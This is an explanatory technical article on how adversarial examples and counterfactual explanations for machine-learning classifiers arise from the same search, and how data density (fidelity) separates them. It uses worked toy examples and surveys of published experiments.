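# Data fidelity as the dividing line between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

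## What are adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations, and why does one search produce both?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier labels it wrongly. A counterfactual explanation is also a slightly altered input with a new label, but it is meant to explain a decision to a person by showing what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. Adversarial examples come from research on software reliability and security, while counterfactual explanations come from philosophy and law. The two are hard to tell apart mathematically because the same calculation produces both. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) proposes one of several ways to separate them, using data fidelity, which is how well a single example fits the distribution of real data. Under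 this distinction, a counterfactual explanation could have occurred among real inputs, whereas an adversarial example would rarely or never do so.

### Classifiers and the data they learn from

A classifier is a function, learned from examples, that takes a list of numbers and returns a label. The two cases used here come from *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020). In the first, a bank's system takes an applicant's salary, capital, number of open loans and so on, and returns "lend" or "refuse". In the second, a postal service's system takes a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale picture of a handwritten digit and returns a number from 0 to 9. The classifier receives the picture as a list of 784 brightness values.

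Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. The applicant's space has a few dimensions, and the handwritten digit's has 784. The classifier divides the space into regions with different labels, separated by a surface called the decision boundary. Altering an input moves its point, and the classifier's answer changes when the point crosses that boundary.

Real inputs occupy very little of the input space. Data density is the value, at a given point, of the probability density from which real inputs are drawn. It is high where real applicants or real digits cluster and close to zero where they almost never occur. An applicant with a salary of £30,000 and two open loans is in a dense region, while one with the same salary and four hundred open loans is in a nearly empty one. Real images fill a far smaller share of their space. Giving each of the 784 pixels in a digit image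 a random brightness produces static and practically never a digit. Handwritten sixes differ in only a modest number of ways, such as slant, stroke thickness and loop size. This motivates the idea that real data lie on or near a data manifold, a thin region of much lower dimension than the space around it. *Towards Speeding up Adversarial Training in Latent Spaces* (2021) states the general form of this "manifold hypothesis", in which real-world data in high-dimensional spaces are expected to concentrate near such a region.

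### The search for a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted an explanation that a bank could give a rejected applicant without describing the inside of a neural network. In their example, now the standard one, a bank refuses a loan to a person with an annual income of £30,000 and says that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The applicant learns something about why the bank refused, has grounds to contest the decision if the income on file is wrong, and knows what to aim for next time. European law has since moved towards this kind of explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a customer whom an Austrian mobile operator had turned away over a credit score, that people are entitled to an explanation of such assessments (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*).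 According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court accepted that it may be enough to explain how a variation in the personal data would have led to a different result.

To find the altered input automatically, Wachter and colleagues minimise a sum of two terms:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one, f(x′) the classifier's score for the altered input, and y′ the score needed for the desired answer. The first term is a prediction loss, which is zero when f(x′) reaches y′ and grows as it falls short. The second is the distance between x and x′. The loss moves the search away from the original input, while the distance keeps it from returning just any approved applicant, however different from the person who asked.

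The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the first term counts against the second. As an invented example, suppose the bank lends at a score of 0.5 and the applicant earns £30,000 and scores 0.2. Each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.02 to the score, and each £10,000 of change counts as one unit of distance. With λ at 1, the search leaves the income at £30,000, because raising it would add more to the distance term than it would take off the score term. With λ at 10 the search stops at £32,500, at 100 it reaches £43,750, and at 1,000 it reaches £44,875, just short of the boundary at £45,000. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target. They also start the search from several random points, because there can be more than one way across a neural network's decision boundary, and treat the different endpoints as alternative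 explanations.

The distance d determines what counts as "close". As a first choice, they take the absolute change in each variable, divide it by the variable's typical spread in the data (the median absolute deviation), and add up the results. The division stops a change of one point in a school grade from counting the same as a change of £1 in income. Adding up absolute changes, rather than squaring them as Euclidean distance does, favours solutions that change only a few variables, which people find easier to follow.

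### The same search on pixels

Four years earlier Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had run nearly the same calculation on images. They looked for a small change r to an image x that would make a network give some chosen label l, by minimising

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. This is again a distance plus a prediction loss. The weight c sits on the distance and not on the loss, but only the balance between the terms matters, so a small c does the work of a large λ.

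The search's results on photographs were unlike the loan example. It altered correctly classified pictures so that the network AlexNet labelled them "ostrich", though they looked unchanged to a human eye. The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 steps in an ordinary digital image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then got a similar result with a single step instead of a full search, changing another network's answer by shifting each input value by 0.007.

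The added pattern looks like noise, but it is far from random. Szegedy and colleagues also distorted handwritten digits with random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Distortions found by the search reduced accuracy to zero at roughly a sixteenth of that strength. Random changes rarely push an image in a direction that causes an error, whereas a search that follows the classifier's score routinely finds one.

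For the simplest classifiers one can prove that the two literatures compute the same thing. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, take a score that is linear in the input, f(x) = w·x + b, where w lists the weight of each variable. With squared Euclidean distance, Wachter and colleagues' objective then has an exact solution. The input moves along w by

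(s − f(x)) / (‖w‖² + λ)

where s is the target score. (Pawelczyk and colleagues put λ on the distance, so here a small λ means more insistence on the target.) As λ shrinks towards zero, this becomes the shortest move that reaches the target at all. DeepFool, a standard attack, takes exactly that step when the target is the decision boundary, and a second well-known attack, by Carlini and Wagner, coincides with it at a matching setting of its own weight. Neural networks are not linear, so the result describes them only near a given input, where a straight line approximates the score tolerably well. But it rules out the thought that some hidden difference in the mathematics makes one method explain and the other deceive.

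Wachter and colleagues called the smallest change that DeepFool looks for "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call the two procedures formally equivalent. Some recent methods use this overlap. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes training classifiers on counterfactuals, where the ones that differ least visibly from the original also serve as adversarial examples, "essentially for free". *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) works in the opposite direction, starting from an adversarial attack and guiding it towards explanations.

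The overlap is a problem, though, for anyone who wants to explain an image classifier. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) report that standard gradient-based searches for image counterfactuals still tend to return adversarial examples. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has roughly 200,000 values, and changing them without regard to what the image shows rarely produces a change that a person could name.

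### Error or real change

Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations both change the classifier's prediction, so that change alone cannot distinguish them. We also need to know whether the new prediction is an error or the input has really changed in a way that justifies it.

Freiesleben illustrates the contrast with altered images of digits. In one, a six loses its lower-left stroke and the classifier labels it a five, which shows that the classifier relies on that stroke to tell the two digits apart. Human readers rely on it too, so the new label is reasonable. In another, a few stray dots surround a zero and the classifier labels it a five, although the true label, the class to which the input belongs by human judgement, is still zero. An attacker could make money from the second image if, as Freiesleben imagines, the postal service pays €5 for every letter it sends to the wrong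 address.

His loan examples follow the same pattern. "With €5,000 more salary and one loan fewer you would have been accepted" is a useful explanation. An applicant who gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she has, however, has tricked the system, because nothing relevant to repayment has changed and probably nobody will check. But *Adversarial Examples and Counterfactual Explanations*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich's statistics group (SLDS), presents "if you had two more pets, your loan application would have been granted" as an example of both kinds at once. It exposes a weakness that an applicant can exploit, and it accurately describes what the bank's system responds to.

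Cases like this show that the two categories can overlap, but not that they are the same. Freiesleben imagines a classifier that correctly labels every input that has a true label. A search could still start from a three and find the most similar nine, which would be a good counterfactual. It could not find an adversarial example, because the classifier would make no errors.

The objective contains only the classifier's score, the target and a distance. It has no term for the true label or for whether an input like x′ could exist. The nearest point across the boundary is often sensible when the input has a handful of meaningful variables, but usually not when it has hundreds or thousands of pixels.

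### Two answers from 2017

Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why attacks on image classifiers do not yield explanations. First, they argued that the standard attacks use unsuitable distance functions, which favour small changes to many variables over clear changes to a few. Second, the altered images appear to lie slightly outside the "space of real-images", and they wrote that a counterfactual should come from a "possible world" at least as much as it should be close to the original. Here they draw on the philosopher David Lewis, for whom "if S had been the case, Q would have been the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. A search that only minimises distance does not ensure that its result is possible.

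Browne and Swift dispute both reasons, but the experiments that Wachter and colleagues ran on tabular data suggest that the second accounts for something that the first cannot. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes that would bring each student to an average prediction. With plain Euclidean distance, the search returned a race of 0.3, although the data record race only as 0 or 1. After they forced race to take one of those two values, the search gave one student a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4 in the United States. Their preferred distance left grade averages alone, but the search still returned values of 0.1 and 0.2 for race until they again restricted the variable by hand. With both the new distance and the restriction, the answers became readable,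 and they showed that two of the five students would have reached an average prediction only if they had had a different exam score and been white.

A better distance removed some impossible students, and a rule about which students can exist removed the others. Such rules are easy to write for three variables, but harder when what is possible depends on combinations of values, and nobody has a list of them for images. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019) give an example of such a combination in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*. A model values a house below £500,000, and a search pushes the valuation above that figure by adding bedrooms without increasing the floor area. Each number is ordinary by itself, but the house no longer resembles houses that really cost more than £500,000. Van Looveren and Klaise conclude that a prediction loss plus a distance does not necessarily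 keep the search on the data manifold.

Wachter and colleagues made the "possible world" remark informally and cited only preliminary work for it, although Goodfellow and colleagues had already observed that classifiers do well on naturally occurring data and fail at points of low probability. Wachter and colleagues did not try to turn the remark into a method for images. They wrote that researchers would need to find out how to characterise natural images before counterfactuals could reliably explain decisions about them. Vaeth and colleagues quote that passage and start from it. They replace "possible world" with the density of real data at the altered input, and call an example counterfactual if that density is high and adversarial if it is low.

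## Why does a tiny unrealistic change flip a classifier when an equally small realistic one does not?

Separating the two kinds of example by density makes sense only because classifiers behave differently where data are sparse. The basic reason is that training adjusts a classifier until it labels the training examples correctly, and those examples all come from the small region where real inputs occur. The classifier still labels every point elsewhere, but training never corrects those labels, so they are a by-product of how it fitted the data within the region.

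### What training leaves free

A linear classifier answers according to the sign of a weighted sum of the input values. Gradient descent, the usual training method, corrects each weight in proportion to how wrong the score was and how large the corresponding input value was. If a corner pixel is zero in every training image, its weight is never corrected and keeps its random initial value. Ordinary test images don't reveal the problem, because the pixel is zero in them too and the weight affects the score only when someone brightens the pixel.

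Real data vary in almost every direction, but in many directions they vary very little. During training, an input value that varies by about a thousandth produces corrections roughly a thousand times smaller than one that varies by about one. If the value is unrelated to the class, these small corrections also conflict and mostly cancel. Training therefore determines how fast the classifier's score changes (its slope) along directions in which real inputs vary substantially, but barely constrains the slope in other directions.

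One neglected direction would do little harm. An image has thousands of them, and a search can push along all of them at once.

### A worked example

In a toy example, each input has 101 coordinates. The first, s, separates two classes, which centre on s = +1 and s = −1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The other 100 coordinates centre on zero in both classes, have a standard deviation of 0.001, and carry no information about the class. The classifier adds up all 101 coordinates and predicts the class from the sign of the sum.

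The classifier's weights on the 100 further coordinates serve no purpose, but they barely affect how it classifies real inputs. The sum of those coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.01, which is tiny compared with the gap between the classes. The classifier gets about 3.0 real inputs in ten million wrong, and one that used s alone would get 2.9 wrong, so a test on a hundred million real inputs would show about one extra mistake.

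The table compares four ways of moving away from the centre of the first class, where s is 1, the other coordinates are zero and the score is 1. It gives the fall in log-density in nats. A fall of one nat divides the density by about 2.7.

| Step from s = 1 | Length | New score | Fall in log-density |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0101 on each further coordinate | 0.101 | −0.01 | about 5,100 nats |
| −0.101 along s | 0.101 | 0.899 | about 0.13 nats |
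| A random direction | 0.101 | usually 0.8 to 1.2 | about 5,050 nats |
| −1.01 along s | 1.01 | −0.01 | about 12 nats |

In the first row, each coordinate moves by 0.0101. A hundred such moves lower the sum by 1.01, which takes the score below zero and flips the answer. The distance grows more slowly than the change in score because Euclidean length is the square root of the summed squares (0.0101 × √100 = 0.101). A step of the same length along s changes only one coordinate, so the score stays near 0.9. Flipping the answer along s takes a step ten times as long.

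The densities differ so much because the effect of a step depends on how widely real data vary in that direction. For each of the 100 further coordinates, a move of 0.0101 is 10.1 standard deviations. In a Gaussian distribution, log-density falls by half the square of the number of standard deviations, so each coordinate lowers it by 51 nats and all 100 lower it by 5,100. The equally long step along s is about half a standard deviation and lowers the density by 12%. A typical real input has a log-density about 50 nats below that of the class centre, because each of its coordinates differs slightly from the centre.

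The random step is about as improbable as the adversarial one, yet it leaves the answer unchanged because its hundred small effects on the score mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues likewise found that heavy random noise did far less damage than a faint distortion found by search. So low density alone does not flip the answer. Where density is low, data never corrected the classifier's slopes, and the search finds the one direction in which the effects of those slopes all add up.

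Adding more idle coordinates makes the problem worse. With 10,000 of them, a step of 0.01 would flip the classifier's answer, yet the classifier would still misclassify only about four in a million real inputs.

### Pockets, linearity and tilted boundaries

The example is artificial, and researchers have disagreed about which parts of it explain the failures of real networks. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets", scattered through the input space as densely as the rational numbers are among the reals. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the analogy with a classifier that tells positive numbers from negative ones, correctly if the number is irrational and wrongly if it is rational. A number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational, so testing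 on random numbers would not reveal the fault, yet every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

The analogy shows that a classifier could have near-perfect accuracy and still have an error next to every input. But as Tanay and Griffin object, it does not explain why training would produce such a strange rule. It is also hard to reconcile with another result from Szegedy and colleagues. They split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They then took distortions made for a network trained on one half and strengthened them somewhat. These also fooled a network trained on the other half 43% of the time, while random noise of the same strength caused errors less than 3% of the time. If the pockets were accidents of one network's training, a second network that had seen none of the same images should not share so many of them.

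Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that tiny perturbations can flip a classifier because the networks are too linear. As in the worked example, many small effects add up. If a perturbation changes each of n input values by ε in whichever direction most harms the classification, and the weights have average size m, the score moves by ε·m·n. The effect grows with the number of values, even though no single value changes by more than ε. Modern networks are not linear overall, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train.

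On this account, adversarial examples fill broad regions instead of fine pockets. To check, Goodfellow and colleagues shifted an image of a 4 back and forth along an attack direction. The network labelled it correctly only in a narrow band around the real image, and the wrong labels stayed stable over a wide range on either side. They also fed a network 10,000 images of random noise. It assigned a digit with more than 50% probability to 98% of them, and its average confidence in those answers was 93%. Linearity would also explain why different networks make the same errors, if networks trained on one task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. When a deep network and a simple linear one both mislabelled an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong label 85% of the time.

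Confident errors away from the data are not inevitable. Radial basis function networks respond strongly only near points they have learned. Goodfellow and colleagues found that such a network still mislabelled 55% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 61% on clean digits. However, because these networks respond only near familiar points, they do not generalise well to new ones.

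Tanay and Griffin accept that linear classifiers can fail in this way but deny that linearity is the cause. They argue that the score of an ordinary image is also a sum over n values, so it grows with n in the same proportion as the effect of the perturbation. They tested this by enlarging images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200. A linear classifier had the same 2.7% error rate at both sizes, and the perturbations that fooled it looked equally strong, although the number of pixels had grown fiftyfold. They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half, so flipping its answer requires repainting the right half, which turns the image into a member of the other class.

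In the worked example, too, setting the 100 idle weights to zero would stop the small adversarial step from working, while leaving the classifier exactly as linear as before. More dimensions do harm there because the class signal stays in one coordinate while the number of idle coordinates grows, which does not happen when one enlarges a picture.

Tanay and Griffin attribute the difference to the angle of the decision boundary. The boundary's tilt is its angle from the plane that lies midway between the two class averages, perpendicular to the line joining them. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data barely vary changes the classification of almost no real inputs, but it brings the boundary very close to every input. For two Gaussian directions with variances of 1 and 10⁻⁶, the second of which matches the further coordinates above, they calculate that increasing the tilt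 from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data. The classifier in the worked example has a tilt of 84 degrees.

They attribute the tilting of the boundary during training, which gains little, partly to overfitting. With weak regularisation, meaning a weak penalty on large weights, a classifier uses low-variance directions to fit a few awkward training examples. Stronger regularisation reduces the tilt. They also allow that a tilt can improve accuracy, because a low-variance direction can still carry some information about the class.

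### A boundary that clings to the data

Tanay and Griffin analyzed flat boundaries. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes a model for deep networks, whose boundaries can bend. Suppose that all real images lie on a horizontal sheet in the middle of a cube, with cats and guacamoles in alternating patches like a chessboard. In the paper's small simulations, the trained boundary is another sheet that lies almost flat against the data, curving gently below the patches of one class and above those of the other. It does not form the vertical walls between patches that one might expect.

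They describe training as two phases. The boundary first moves quickly to lie close to the data, then develops shallow dimples that put the training examples on their correct sides. They compare this to hammering a thin sheet of metal into shape. Shallow dimples are easier to form than walls between the classes, but they work only if the classifier's score changes steeply at right angles to the surface on which the data lie. That steepness also lets a small change flip the classification. An attacker can move a cat image a short distance off that surface, into a region where the network outputs "guacamole" for images that look nothing like guacamole, instead of changing the cat until it resembles guacamole. This would also explain why perturbations look like noise, since the step is roughly at right angles to any direction that makes a cat look more like something else.

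Shamir and colleagues' account differs from the older ones mainly in where it places the decision boundary. They argue that training puts the boundary very close to the data, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a network errs far from the data because it extrapolates linearly with too much confidence. Under both accounts, as under Tanay and Griffin's, we should expect adversarial examples just off the data manifold, where density is low.

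### Do perturbations really leave the data?

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, measured the direction of attacks on data whose shape they knew exactly. Their two classes were concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, with 1,000 training points on each. They varied the codimension, the number of dimensions in the space beyond those of the manifold, by placing the circles in spaces with more and more unused dimensions. A circle is one-dimensional, so it has codimension 1 in a plane. They trained a network 20 times, attacked it, and measured the angle between each perturbation and the normal space, the set of directions perpendicular to the circle.

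In codimensions 1, 10, 100 and 500, the shares of perturbations within 10 degrees of the normal space were 88%, 97%, 96% and 93%. By simple geometry, the shares for random directions would be about 11%, 41%, 92% and 99.99%, because almost every direction in a high-dimensional space leads off a circle. Only the perturbations in codimensions 1 and 10 left the circle much more often than random directions would. Even there, the directions off the circle include the one towards the other circle, which any competent classifier must respond to. The angles show that the network's score hardly changes along a circle, which is correct because every point on it has the same label, but they do not show that the network responds to the unused dimensions.

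In a second experiment in the same paper, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell added those unused dimensions without changing the circles, and the networks became steadily easier to fool. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training point, correctly labelled essentially all the adversarial examples that had fooled the networks. A step into an unused dimension adds the same amount to the input's squared distance from every training point, so the closest point doesn't change. The weakness therefore comes from how a network fills in the space between and around the data, not merely from the data being sparse.

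Their sampling argument explains why more ordinary data would not fix this vulnerability. The number of examples needed to cover a manifold depends on the manifold's own dimension. But making a classifier correct everywhere within a small distance of the manifold means covering a tube around it, which has as many dimensions as the whole space. The number of examples needed to cover that tube grows with each unused dimension added, even though the data stay the same.

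Shamir and colleagues made similar measurements on real images. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and then rebuilds it, and measured how much farther an attack has to go when restricted to the manifold. The last column below gives the ratio that would follow if the classifier's slope were spread evenly over all directions, so that attacks along the manifold had to go farther only because they had fewer directions available.

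| Images | Dimensions of input / manifold | Extra distance for attacks along the manifold | Expected from an even slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 / 16 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 / 128 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 150,528 / 3,584 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

Attacks that had to stay off the manifold, by contrast, went only 1% to 3% farther than unrestricted ones. The clearest answer to why a small unrealistic change succeeds where an equally small realistic one fails is that, on these images, a realistic change has to be about four to six times larger. Most of that difference comes from the number of unrealistic directions. Per direction, the network was steeper off the manifold than along it only on CIFAR-10, and on the digits it was clearly steeper along the manifold. These results support the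 account in which small effects add up across many directions better than the idea that training makes the network especially steep at right angles to the data. The manifold was an estimate, and for the photographs it covered just two classes from each dataset.

The restricted attacks also looked different. Along the manifold, the search shortened an aeroplane's wings and recoloured it towards a bird, while off the manifold it added faint noise around the object. The first result resembles a counterfactual explanation and the second a standard adversarial example, although both came from the same network and nearly the same search. (Some realistic inputs fool classifiers too, so the match is not perfect.)

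Angles and distances are only indirect evidence about density. Song, Kim and colleagues estimated density directly in *PixelDefend* (2017). They trained a PixelCNN, a network that estimates the probability of an image one pixel at a time, on ordinary images, and ranked each test image's likelihood among those of the training images. Clean test images were spread fairly evenly through the ranking, while attacked images clustered at the improbable end, regardless of the attack or classifier used. As in the worked example, random noise can also make an image improbable without changing its label. The result therefore supports the claim that the usual attacks produce low-density images, but it does not show that low density causes the error.

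These are mostly older experiments on small images and networks, and later work has broadly agreed with them. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers on how training data affect robustness and reports that adversarial examples commonly turn up in low-density regions. It adds that most of these papers ran experiments only on images and derived their theory from very simple distributions. *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* runs a stronger kind of test by changing the classifier's gradients. It forces them to line up with the main ways in which the data vary and finds that the model then resists gradient-based attacks better. The same idea may explain why training on adversarial examples helps, since *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that this training removes the tilt along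 low-variance directions.

### When the noise carries information

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of the off-manifold slopes are useful, whereas the accounts so far treat them all as useless leftovers. The paper defines a feature as any function that maps the input to a number. A feature f is useful if it correlates with the label y (+1 or −1), meaning that the average of y·f(x) over the data is above zero. It is robust if the correlation remains when an attacker makes the worst small change to each input. Features that are useful but not robust help a classifier on ordinary data, and an attacker can exploit them to cause errors. Training only for accuracy does not favor "has ears" over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well.

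Their main experiment distinguishes useful patterns from leftovers. They picked a new label for each training image, in one version at random, and altered the image very slightly until an existing classifier gave it that label. To a person, all the resulting pictures look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these pictures still achieved good accuracy on ordinary images with their ordinary labels.

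This experiment would fail in the worked example. A new classifier would learn to rely on the 100 extra coordinates, because nothing else would predict the new labels. Those coordinates contain no information about the class of real inputs, so the classifier would do no better than guessing on them. The new classifier did succeed on photographs, which suggests that the perturbations contained patterns that are actually associated with cats.

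Changing the example shows how such patterns affect density. In the new version, each further coordinate averages +0.0005 in the first class and −0.0005 in the second, with the same standard deviation of 0.001. One of them alone would identify the class only 69% of the time, but all 100 together identify it as reliably as s does, and the best possible classifier gives their combined evidence the same weight as the evidence from s. Shifting each further coordinate by −0.001 from the centre of the first class is a step of length just 0.01, but it gives all 100 coordinates values typical of the second class. The evidence from s for the first class then exactly balances the evidence from the other coordinates for the second, so any further shift in the same direction flips even the best possible classifier.

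The log-density falls by only about 49 nats, compared with 5,100 for the original example, so the altered input is about as probable as an ordinary real one. If the shift starts from an ordinary input instead of the class centre, the result is typically about 50 nats below the usual level, which is still unusual but far less extreme than the original example. The remaining improbability arises because s fits one class and the faint coordinates fit the other.

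The claim by Ilyas and colleagues still allows a line based on data density, but it weakens the usual reason for drawing one. If the slopes are leftovers, a low-density example shows how the classifier behaves where training did not shape its behaviour, and an explanation can reasonably leave that out. If the slopes follow real patterns, the same example shows something the classifier learned from the data and uses on every ordinary input. The new label is wrong by human judgement, but the classifier reached it with a rule that usually works.

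Researchers dispute how closely real networks resemble the altered example. Ilyas and colleagues themselves allow for other causes, and cite adversarial examples built by Preetum Nakkiran from which a new classifier cannot learn anything that carries over to ordinary images. Shamir and colleagues explain the mislabelling experiment geometrically. They argue that the altered images form a slightly displaced copy of the manifold, and that a boundary that clings to this copy and dimples to fit the new labels ends up close to the original boundary. They support this with a sketch of the case where there are two labels and every image gets the wrong one. It is less clear how the argument would work for labels chosen at random among ten classes.

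Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether the faint patterns should count as features. They built image sets that contained only robust or only non-robust features, and trained models on them in several ways, including ordinary training with labels and diffusion, in which a model learns to restore images from noise without labels. They then measured how accurate a simple classifier could be using what each model had learned, as a share of the accuracy reached with natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the non-robust features kept 65% of that accuracy after training with labels but only 14% after diffusion. The robust features kept 88% and 86%, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

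That is a fair reason to doubt that the patterns capture what a cat is. It matters less for explaining a classifier, because most classifiers that people want explained did learn from labels, and shortcuts are part of what they learned. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that methods which force explanations to look meaningful to people hide features that the model uses. In their view, getting explanations that are both readable and faithful requires changing how the model is trained.

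## How does data fidelity define the difference?

Vaeth and colleagues define both kinds of example by a distance, a label and a density. The original input x is a real one, x′ is an altered version of it, and t is the target label. By their definition, x′ is a counterfactual explanation if it meets three conditions:

- **Closeness:** d(x′, x) ≤ δ. The altered input lies within a distance δ (delta) of the original.
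- **Validity:** p_cl(t | x′) > p_cl(j | x′) for every other label j. The classifier gives the target label a higher probability than any other label.
- **Fidelity:** p_data(x′) ≥ ε. The density of real data at the altered input is at least ε (epsilon).

An adversarial example meets the same closeness and validity conditions as a counterfactual explanation. The definitions differ only in density, which is at most ε for an adversarial example. The user chooses the distance function and both thresholds. Validity requires only that the target label be the most probable, so a probability of 51% is enough when there are two classes.

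### Fidelity and plausibility

Vaeth and colleagues chose "fidelity" over the older words "plausibility" and "realism" because they wanted a term for one measurable property, the likelihood of an example under the data distribution. The older words mean more than that. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) calls a counterfactual plausible if it follows the distribution of real inputs in the target class. A plausible counterfactual for the class "seven" therefore has to look like a seven, whereas any image that looks like a real digit would meet the fidelity condition alone.

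The term "data fidelity" can be confusing because much of the explanation literature already uses "fidelity" for how well an explanation agrees with the model's predictions. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that every valid counterfactual has full fidelity in that sense, since the classifier itself assigned the new label. The same is true of every adversarial example, so this kind of fidelity cannot separate the two. Altmeyer's team used three methods to alter an image of a nine so that the classifier labelled it a seven. The classifier was very confident in all three results, but one was almost indistinguishable from the original nine, one looked like an adversarial example, and only the third looked much like a seven.

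### The definitions on the toy data

In the toy data from the previous section, two classes centre on s = 1 and s = −1, and 100 further coordinates barely vary. Suppose the original input sits at the centre of the first class and the density threshold is 2 nats below the peak, so the density at a counterfactual must be at least 14% of the density at a class centre. The standard deviation of s within each class is 0.2, so log-density falls by 2 nats at a distance of 0.4 from a centre. The nearest input that meets the threshold and gets the other label is therefore at s = −0.6, which is 1.6 from the original.

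The definitions rightly count the short step through the 100 further coordinates, which ends about 5,100 nats below the peak, as adversarial. But they also count a point just past s = 0, with the other coordinates at their averages, as adversarial, because it is about 12 nats below the peak. That point lies midway between the classes, where even the best possible classifier could only guess, so it does not fool the classifier in any ordinary sense. The definitions have no separate category for ambiguous inputs, so they count an ambiguous input as adversarial whenever real data are sparse between the classes.

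*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) adds a density condition to the search for the nearest input with the target label. Its method gradually changes an image into a member of another class. In most of the paper's examples, the classifier's answer flips early, and the remaining steps make the image a convincing member of the new class. The sequence is similar in the toy data, where the answer flips after 1.0 of the 1.6 units and the other 0.6 serve only to reach the density threshold.

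### Affirmative examples

Vaeth and colleagues also introduce the affirmative example, in effect a counterfactual to the counterfactual. It lies within δ of the counterfactual, has a density of at least ε, and receives the original label. In the toy data, the nearest affirmative to the counterfactual at s = −0.6 is at s = +0.6. These points mark the edges of the gap between the classes, so comparing them shows the smallest change that alters the label when both inputs are sufficiently dense.

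The original input usually meets the same three conditions, because it is as far from the counterfactual as the counterfactual is from it. An affirmative is useful when it is closer to the counterfactual than the original is. Vaeth and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities who were not wearing glasses. The counterfactuals added glasses, and the affirmatives removed them. On average, the counterfactuals were 0.2 units from the affirmatives and 0.6 units from the originals. This suggests that the counterfactuals also changed much that had nothing to do with glasses, and that the affirmatives kept many of those changes. Comparing a counterfactual with its affirmative therefore isolates the glasses better than comparing it with the original. The method also worked when the counterfactual had to add glasses, a smile and blond hair together.

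### What the two thresholds decide

Whether an input has a counterfactual depends on both δ and ε. In the toy data, the nearest input with the other label is just under 0.1 away, so a smaller δ allows neither adversarial examples nor counterfactuals. With the density threshold 2 nats below the peak, any δ between 0.1 and 1.6 allows adversarial examples but no counterfactuals. A user who set δ to 1.5 would conclude that the decision has no counterfactual explanation, but would find one by raising δ to 1.7.

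Moving the density threshold has a similar effect:

| Density threshold | Nearest counterfactual | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats below the peak | s = −0.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 nats below | s = −0.6 | 1.6 |
| 8 nats below | s = −0.2 | 1.2 |
| 50 nats below | s = 0.09, with a shift of −0.0009 in each further coordinate | 0.91 |

As in the last row, typical real inputs in this data lie about 50 nats below the peak. A threshold of 2 nats would therefore reject practically every real input. It gave a sensible answer above only because the example kept the 100 further coordinates at exactly zero. To accept about half of all real inputs, the threshold has to be near 50 nats, but then it also accepts the ambiguous point at s = 0.

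A point can even meet the density condition while lying on the first class's side. An input with the values in the last row is more than 80 times as likely to come from the first class as from the second, but the shifts in the further coordinates push the classifier's sum below zero. Real inputs almost never have s = 0.09, but the density condition depends only on the total, and the point's further coordinates are slightly closer to average than usual, which offsets the odd value of s.

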